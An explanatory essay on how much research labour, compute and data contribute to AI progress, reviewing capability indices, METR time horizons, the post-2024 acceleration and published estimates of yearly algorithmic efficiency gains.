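# Whether research effort drives progress toward transformative AI, and what rates of progress show

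## What does it mean to say that research effort drives AI progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s. Over the same years, companies hired more researchers and engineers, bought more chips, ran more experiments and paid for more and better data. Because all of these grew together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The answer affects forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. Hiring more researchers, or using AI systems that do research themselves, could make it arrive much earlier if progress depends mostly on the amount of research, but would change the date less if progress depends mostly on the supply of chips.

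The endpoint of many such forecasts is transformative AI, which would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, gives three ways for a system to qualify. AI could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then causes a change of that size. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main cause of such a change. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, because a system with a few very strong abilities might be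 enough.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Because the definition of transformative AI is this loose, any claim that a piece of work brings it forward by some number of months is also imprecise.

### The inputs

Research labour is the work of thinking up, building and testing improvements to AI. People do most of it, and AI systems do a growing share. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Experimental compute is the computing power used for trial runs and tests, as opposed to the final training of a model for release. Research effort includes both research labour and experimental compute.

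Outsiders easily overlook experimental compute, and it is probably large. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6 per cent of that on the final training of models it released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the estimates are 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The remainder includes synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and models that were never released, as well as experiments. Research likely accounts for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run.

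In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a February 2026 essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho attributes the expense to the need to test changes on large models. Many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, he writes, and only a large test can show which ones do.

Data is the remaining input, and it overlaps with training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use the standard approximation

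training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. More text therefore means more compute automatically. When someone says that data matters separately from compute, the claim is mostly about the quality and kind of data.

### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Software progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed, whether it comes from algorithms or data. Strictly, algorithmic progress is only the part that comes from better algorithms, though many papers use the term for all software progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since some reference date, which puts software and hardware on one scale.

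Suppose a laboratory needs 100 units of training compute to reach a certain test score. Two years later, better methods reach the same score with 25 units, so software efficiency has risen fourfold. The laboratory now trains its new model on 1,000 units. Its effective compute is 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 units, which is 40 times the original 100, with a factor of 4 from software and a factor of 10 from hardware. Because the factors multiply, analysts usually compare their logarithms. Here log 4 / log 40 is about 0.38, so software accounts for about 38 per cent of the gain and hardware for about 62 per cent.

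The real figures are much bigger. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their estimates for 2014 to 2023 and got a gain of about 22,000 times from better methods for pre-training, the long initial phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Physical compute grew a millionfold over the same period. They warn that they did not directly observe a gain close to 22,000 between any two models in their dataset.

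Effective compute also rests on the assumption that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models, which may well be false. The savings from some innovations depend on scale. Such an innovation might reduce the compute a small model needs by half and the compute a large one needs by nine tenths, so no single figure would describe its effect on efficiency. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a bigger one, causes a different problem because it greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does not let anyone surpass the bigger model with the same amount of compute.

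Nobody observes software efficiency directly either. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually estimate it as a residual, the improvement left over after accounting for growth in training compute. Economists measure productivity the same way, and both methods share a weakness, which is that the residual includes whatever the analyst failed to measure. For software efficiency, it includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, and Ho and colleagues say their method cannot separate the two.

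### Three claims in one verb

"Research effort drives AI progress" can be a claim about how much of past progress came from research effort, how much more progress additional effort would produce, or how effort affects when transformative AI arrives. People conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The accounting claim is about what share of past gains came with each input. Ho and colleagues estimated these shares using Shapley values, a game-theory technique that averages what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could be added. They credited 60 to 95 per cent of the performance gains to compute scaling (bigger models and datasets) and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied 809 language models released between late 2022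 and early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute. In their data, the compute used to train the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while improvements shared across the field were worth a factor of 7.5.

Both studies compare training compute with software, and neither includes research labour, so the other 10 or 20 per cent should not be read as the researchers' contribution. Software progress came from both people and experiments. Part of the growth in compute may also have resulted from research, since investors pay for larger training runs when earlier ones have worked.

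The marginal claim is about a change: how much faster would progress go with more effort? The usual measure is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. For an output Y and an input X,

elasticity = (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y).

With an elasticity of 0.5, ten per cent more of the input yields about five per cent more output. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to connect an input's effect at the margin with its contribution to past growth. The growth rate of research effort is the sum of each input's elasticity times its growth rate. An input can therefore matter a great deal at the margin but account for a tiny share of past growth, because the input itself grew little. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the point.

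| Input (invented figures) | Elasticity | Growth per year | Contribution to growth in research effort | Share of that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 0.7 | 2% | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points | 10% |
| Experimental compute | 0.3 | 40% | 0.3 × 40 = 12 points | 90% |

Compute accounts for nine tenths of the past growth in this laboratory's research effort. Even so, adding ten per cent more researchers would raise research effort by about 7 per cent, while adding ten per cent more compute would raise it by only about 3 per cent.

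The manager still has to consider prices, because ten per cent more researchers may cost far more than ten per cent more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that two things hold if a laboratory buys its research at the lowest possible cost. Each input's elasticity equals its share of spending, and an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whichever input it is spent on. If the laboratory budgets badly, the shares reflect only what its managers believe about the value of each input.

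Any elasticity holds only for small changes around the present mix of researchers and compute. With ten times the researchers on the same chips, each could run only a tenth as many experiments, and at some point more hiring might achieve almost nothing, which is what people mean by a compute bottleneck. Each elasticity also describes only one step between labour and capability. Labour raises research effort, effort raises software efficiency by an amount that depends on the returns to research, and efficiency raises capability. The elasticities of these steps multiply, so labour can have a large effect on research effort but a small one on capability.

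Forecasters care most about the timing claim, which says how much sooner transformative AI would arrive with extra research effort. Estimating this requires knowing the marginal effect of that effort, how far away the goal is, and what else is contributing to progress, among other things. The same marginal effect can therefore change the arrival date by very different amounts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that transformative AI requires ten more doublings of effective compute, and that software and training compute each supply one doubling a year, so the goal is five years off. Extra research effort that permanently speeds up software progress by a tenth would bring the date forward by just under three months. If training compute had stopped growing, the goal would be ten years off and the same extra effort would save about eleven months. If training compute kept growing but the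 extra effort lasted only one year, it would save 18 days.

Actual forecasts are sensitive in the same way. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, originally gave a median date of around 2050. Ho's essay for Epoch AI reports the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. That is a large correction, but it doesn't show how much research effort determines the speed of software progress.

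### Trends that would continue anyway

An exogenous trend is one that would continue at the same rate whatever people did. Ho and colleagues fitted a model that treats software progress as exogenous. Their effective model size is N × exp(a × (Y − Y₀)), where Y is the calendar year, Y₀ a reference year and a the rate of improvement, and their effective data has the same form. The formula has no term for researchers, so it implies that efficiency would improve just as fast without any. This is a reasonable simplification for measuring past progress, but using the formula to forecast assumes that more effort cannot speed progress up.

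The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that Cotra estimated future algorithmic progress and converted it into an equivalent amount of training compute, whereas later forecasting models derive software efficiency from research inputs. One of these, *GATE* (2025), makes both hardware and software efficiency depend on research and development.

Much confusion comes from calling a trend "exogenous" without saying whose actions it is independent of. In a field of 5,000 equally productive researchers (another invented figure), one person supplies 0.02 per cent of the labour. With an elasticity of 0.7, that person's departure lowers the field's research effort by 0.014 per cent, too little to see on a chart. The trend is therefore exogenous to that researcher for all practical purposes. This does not mean it would survive if all 5,000 left.

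Progress can be steady and still depend on a growing amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where stable growth has required more and more research.

### Compute, ideas or data

People on different sides of the debate partly misunderstand one another because they tend to make different kinds of claims. Those who emphasise computing power often cite the share of progress attributed to it, while those who emphasise ideas are usually arguing about what additional research would contribute, or what would have happened without some discovery.

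On the view that progress follows computing power, researchers do useful work, but what they can discover and exploit depends on the machines they have. The best-known statement of this view is Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use computation work best in the long run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends the idea to software, suggesting that the regular growth of compute may explain the measured rate of algorithmic progress better than a stream of new innovations does.

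On the view that ideas and the people who find them drive progress, computing power is only as useful as the available methods make it. The standard example is the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies modern language models. Ho and colleagues estimated that it saved as much compute as nearly two years of the field's ordinary algorithmic progress. They add that this estimate may be too low if the design also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

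On the view that progress follows data, much of what researchers have credited to cleverer algorithms came from better training material: filtered text, synthetic text and exercises aimed at the skills developers want. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho says Beren Millidge makes the best case for this view and finds it largely persuasive, but notes that some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still found very fast progress. People write some of the new training material and computers generate the rest, so a gain that came through data may still have come originally from labour or compute.

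## How fast are AI capabilities and the inputs to them growing?

Estimating how much each input contributed to AI progress requires growth rates for both capabilities and inputs. Capabilities are harder to measure because they have no natural unit. The two most widely discussed measures come from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, and the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

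### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model scores between 0 and 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues explain that a single benchmark can rank models only within a limited range of ability, because bad and extremely bad models both score 0, while good and extremely good ones both score 100. A benchmark therefore becomes less useful as models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range by linking benchmarks. When the same models have taken an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second test is. The index included 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

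The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model should score 50 per cent when C equals D. Two benchmarks in the index, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

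Epoch AI estimates all the values of C, D and α together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. Leaving out compute matters here because an index built partly on compute would rise with it by construction.

The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but only if the formula is right. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine the size of the intervals. It adds that benchmarks are "substantially endogenous to the models", because people write new tests with current models in mind.

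According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best available score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later calculation, from September 2026, Epoch AI put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. The highest score in that calculation is 162.5 (90 per cent interval 159.3 to 165.8), for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

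### Time horizons

METR's unit, the 50 per cent time horizon, is easier to grasp. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI system spends on them. The system is usually several times faster than a human on tasks it completes.

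METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and relies on expert estimates. It then runs the AI system on every task, currently six times each, and checks the runs for cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

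where t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when t equals h. The curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's, except that human working time takes the place of an estimated difficulty.

A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

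The estimated growth in the time horizon depends heavily on which years are included in the fit. The first row below is from Kwa and colleagues. The others are from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks that METR released in January 2026. The last column converts each doubling time into yearly growth.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
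| Since 2019, Time Horizon 1.1 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

The January 2026 figures all predate 3 March, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, or about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The broad trend still holds, but the 89-day doubling time now looks somewhat too short. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

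Measurement error at the longest time horizons is a bigger problem. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon would take nearly a year to grow that much. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

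In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its log, with a 50 per cent horizon of around 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That model was still the newest entry in August. The psychologist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent success is a low bar, and that a stricter one would leave plenty of room for measurement on the existing tasks. The model's 80 per cent horizon is about 4 hours.

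People disagree about whether either number describes real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that its testers probably take longer than someone who already knows the project, because they start each task without context. These faults affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. If the benchmark exaggerated every model's horizon tenfold, the doubling time would be the same, and the growth rate would be wrong only if the exaggeration changed over time.

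In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do on real research tasks. He estimates that AI systems reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolations give time horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's time horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. The exact ratios are uncertain because he adjusts OpenAI's data and converts ECI scores to time horizons. His comparison is still a good reason to apply the doubling times only to well-specified software tasks, and to expect slower growth on messier ones.

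### Computing power, staff and money

The data on inputs are patchier. Companies now rarely disclose the training compute of their best models, so outsiders estimate it from chip supplies, prices and speed. In their study of algorithms, Ho and colleagues used an estimate that training compute grew a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, or between four and five times a year. That estimate ends before capabilities sped up. For 2026 models such as Mythos, outsiders are mostly guessing from the company's total supply of chips.

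The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. That figure excludes chips from other companies, such as those Google designs. If this estimate and the one for training runs are roughly right, the largest runs were using a growing share of the world's chips or running for longer, and neither trend can continue indefinitely.

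Spending is better documented because listed companies report it. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) put the combined capital expenditure of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $241 billion in 2024 and more than $400 billion in 2025, a rise of at least two thirds. The 2025 figure was a projection made in the last days of that year. Capital expenditure is only a loose guide to the growth of compute, because it also pays for buildings and ordinary cloud services, and because a dollar buys more computation each year.

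Revenue, which pays for some of the next round of chips, grew faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. The 2026 figure extrapolates a few months of growth to a full year.

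Staff numbers are the weakest of the four. Published head counts usually mix researchers with sales and support staff, and researchers' work can change without anyone being hired. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers moved over. Researchers now hand much of their coding to AI agents, so even a perfect head count would miss the work those agents do.

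### Why these series cannot divide the credit

Suppose that a laboratory's capability score depends on two inputs, compute and research staff. Each doubling of compute adds a points and each doubling of staff adds b points. Compute doubles k times a year and staff s times a year. Then

yearly gain in score = a × k + b × s.

An analyst who observes the score and both inputs knows the gain, k, and s, but still has one equation with two unknowns. In an invented example, compute doubles twice a year, staff doubles every two years (s = 0.5), and the score rises by 14 points a year.

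| Points per doubling of compute (a) | Points per doubling of staff (b) | Yearly gain | Gain from doubling staff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 14 + 0 = 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 16 |
| 0 | 28 | 0 + 14 = 14 | 28 |

All four rows fit the past perfectly, but each implies a different result if the laboratory doubled its staff and bought no more chips. Another ten years of the same growth would not help choose between them, because every year gives the same equation. A fifth row could fit just as well by crediting all 14 points to the passage of time and none to either input.

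The data can distinguish the rows only if the inputs' growth rates change relative to each other. If compute doubled three times in some year while staff grew as before, the predicted gain would be 21 points under the first row and 14 under the last. Input growth does vary from year to year, so the data contain some information, but the variation is small compared with the errors. The interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is more than six points wide. Extra researchers or chips may also take a year or more to affect a released model.

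Progress in capabilities also drives spending, because successful models attract money for more chips and people. Spending and capabilities would therefore be strongly correlated even if additional spending achieved little.

### The acceleration since 2024

A change in the trend is more informative than the trend itself, because some input or method must have changed with it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the ECI sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40 per cent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

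April 2024 is too early to match the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released that September. The fitted date is probably early because the change was partly a jump, and two joined straight lines fitted to a series with a jump tend to bend before it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130 in June 2024, and o1-mini reached 136.6 less than three months later. The earlier pace would have added only about 2 points in that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that a pair of independent linear trends predicted the data better than the other curves tested, and that three of the four metrics showed a strong acceleration, seemingly because of reasoning models.

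The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo holds the record in April 2024 with only 127.6. Most of the rise of 8 points a year before the break must therefore come from GPT-4 and earlier models, and Epoch AI calls its scores from before 2023 highly uncertain. Starting the baseline just after GPT-4 would make it much slower and the acceleration much larger.

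There is fairly good evidence that reasoning training caused faster progress, but it may not be the only cause. Epoch AI's trend for the best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by only 6 points a year. Yet these models also improved faster towards the end. Their top score rose from 132.7 in September 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, a rate of about 12 points a year, which is close to the overall pace of 14. Comparing models from the same company gives cleaner evidence. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which adds reasoning training to the same base model, in January 2025. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, although the added training used only a fraction of the compute that had gone into the base model. Reasoning training does not always help this much. The reasoning version of Google's Gemini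 2.0 Flash scores 136.2, compared with 135.2 for the original.

This is weaker evidence for ideas over computing power than it first appears, because reasoning training also gave developers a new and productive use for chips. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that progress was unusually fast because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training compute. If it uses 1 unit of compute and the rest of training uses 100, a developer can increase it a hundredfold while the total only rises from 101 to 200. After that, reinforcement learning cannot grow much faster than the whole budget. The post therefore predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown by the middle of 2026. Its record score rose at about 15 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

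Faster growth in inputs may instead explain the most recent part of the acceleration. Naam reports an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, ruled out faster compute growth as the reason for that company's speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI assistance.

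### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 come close to providing the observation needed in the two-input example. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, in February 2025, and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has published neither figure. GPT-5 still scores higher on the ECI, at 150 compared with 137.6, a gain equal to nearly eleven months of progress at the recent pace.

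So training compute alone does not determine how capable a model is, even among models released by the same company half a year apart. A forecast of GPT-5's score based on its training compute and GPT-4.5's methods would have been badly wrong.

The case is much weaker evidence against compute in general. Scaling worked for GPT-4.5, which scored about 8 points above the last version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous main model without reasoning training, and set the record for non-reasoning models. GPT-5's training compute doesn't include the extra computation it does while answering. It also leaves out the compute used in work on earlier reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, which produced GPT-5's methods. Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI suggest that a single model's training total can miss most of what a company spends on research compute. OpenAI's researchers and its experimental compute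 both contributed to GPT-5, and a fall in training compute doesn't show how much each contributed.

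## How fast is AI software improving, and how well is that known?

Most recent estimates of software progress in language models fall between 2 and 20 times a year. At the low end, a developer can match last year's result with half the training compute, and at the high end with a twentieth. Because these gains compound, after three years the same result would take an eighth of the original compute at the low end and one 8,000th at the high end.

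Analysts estimate the rate of software progress in two ways, which Anson Ho calls "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics" in his essay for Epoch AI. In the first, they choose a level of capability, look for models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measure how fast the compute needed falls. In the second, they fit an equation relating capability to compute and release date across many models, and calculate the rate from the fitted equation.

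### Fixing a level of capability

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the first method to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a standard test. They then worked out how many operations later networks needed to reach the same accuracy:

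training compute = passes through the training images × operations per pass.

AlexNet took 90 passes through the training data, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4, with half as many operations per pass. This reduced the computation required by a factor of about 90/4 × 2 = 45, or 44 with unrounded figures. Over seven years, efficiency therefore improved by a factor of 44^(1/7), or 1.7, per year. Hernandez and Brown give the doubling time for efficiency as 16 months.

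The 44-fold efficiency gain depends on small choices about training. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 passes through the data, and if its training had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother training schedule often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient. The yearly rate varies less, since a 30-fold gain over seven years works out to 1.6 times a year and a 44-fold gain to 1.7.

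The rate also varies between tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, or nearly 4-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress, because it measures gains only after some system has the capability. The 44-fold figure therefore leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier methods.

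A bigger weakness is that the estimate can depend heavily on which accuracy threshold is chosen. As Epoch AI reports, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found in a 2022 study of image recognition that moving from an easy threshold to a hard one can change the estimated pace about tenfold. An old network can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so new methods seem to save little. But it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes new methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. Hernandez and Brown got almost the same doubling time, 17 months, when they tried a higher threshold, but they tested only two.

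For language models, the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues used this method as a check. The compute needed to match GPT-2, Gopher and Megatron-LM halved every 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months respectively, which means it fell by factors of 4.1, 3.3 and 1.7 a year. Few models with known training compute perform at about the same level, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, or a factor of 5¹² (about 240 million) a year.

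### Fitting an equation

A fitted equation removes the need to pick a level because it in effect averages over many levels, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains. But it needs a lot of data, and good data are scarce.

In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of capability was loss, the error a model makes when predicting the next piece of text, here on Wikipedia articles and an older collection called Penn Treebank. In simplified form, their equation is

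loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀)),

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and Y the date. The exponent β measures how much more text helps, and β_year measures how much a year of better software helps. Their ratio, β_year/β, therefore converts a year into an equivalent amount of text. The estimates are 0.036 and 0.040, so the ratio is 0.9 and a year of progress is worth e^0.9, or about 2.5 times as much text. The same calculation for model size, 0.004/0.068, gives a factor of only 1.06. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two factors multiply to about 2.6 times a year.

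The published median is close to that, with a halving time of 8.4 months, or an improvement of 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The split between text and model size is much less reliable than the total, because neither yearly coefficient is statistically significant on its own and a higher value of one tends to go with a lower value of the other.

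Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier fitted a similar equation to about a hundred vision models and found that efficiency doubled every nine months. Their interval of 4 to 25 months includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16.

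Ho and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 22,000 times for 2014 to 2023, or 3.0 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the 22,000 figure for 2012 to 2023, which would mean only 2.5 times a year. The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400 times, while 7.8 months gives about 14,700. The yearly rate is safer to quote because a difference of less than three weeks in the halving time doubles the total.

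Using small experiments and published estimates, the 2026 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 6,930-fold gain over the same eleven years, or 2.2 times a year. Most of that gain comes from innovations that save more at larger scale. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, far fewer than today's, the total gain could be only 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year.

Ho and colleagues divide the credit between scaling and algorithms differently depending on which models they compare. Between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM (a better design of the same type), bigger models and datasets account for 59 per cent of the predicted improvement and more efficient algorithms for 41 per cent. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, the shares are 93 and 7 per cent. They found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed after the transformer appeared, and think its share most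 likely shrank because compute grew so much faster.

### Newer estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with the combined benchmark scores behind the ECI, on a different scale. Their equation is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same capability.

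The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the four models within each family share methods and data and differ mainly in scale. k averaged 0.168. Among the best models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so software improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

This figure is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone has a k of 0.20, which gives a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a factor of 20. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

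The paper's alternative methods widen the range of estimates further. Estimating k from all models with known training compute gave 2.7 times a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the estimate counts some of the software progress as an effect of compute. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20 times a year. Holding the level of capability fixed gave estimates from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

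Aaron Scher got even higher estimates by measuring the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a fixed level of capability that someone has already achieved. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, written in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, the median across capability levels is 16 times a year. Scher expected about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. This kind of progress, called catch-up progress, may be faster than progress at the frontier. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed how much such data can show but agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress.

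In a 2025 paper on forecasting time horizons, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker fitted an equation and estimated that AI software improves by a factor of 3 a year. Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI lists their 95 per cent interval as 2 to 40. After surveying all these results, Ho estimates a factor of around 10 a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. His 80 per cent interval is 2 to 50, and he suggests that his answer could shift from day to day.

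| Source | What it measures | Method | Progress per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Fixed level | 1.7 times | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | Fitted equation | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | Fitted equation | 6 times | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Scher for MIRI | Catch-up progress | Fixed level | 16 times (median) | 2 to 200 (80%, around his guess of 20) |
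| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | Fitted equation | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | Judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The newer figures are mostly higher, but that doesn't establish that software progress has sped up. The 2024 study measured only how well models predict text, whereas the benchmark scores also reflect some of the gains from post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training. Ho thinks an acceleration is possible, but the table doesn't show how much of the increase comes from an acceleration and how much from the change in what people measured.

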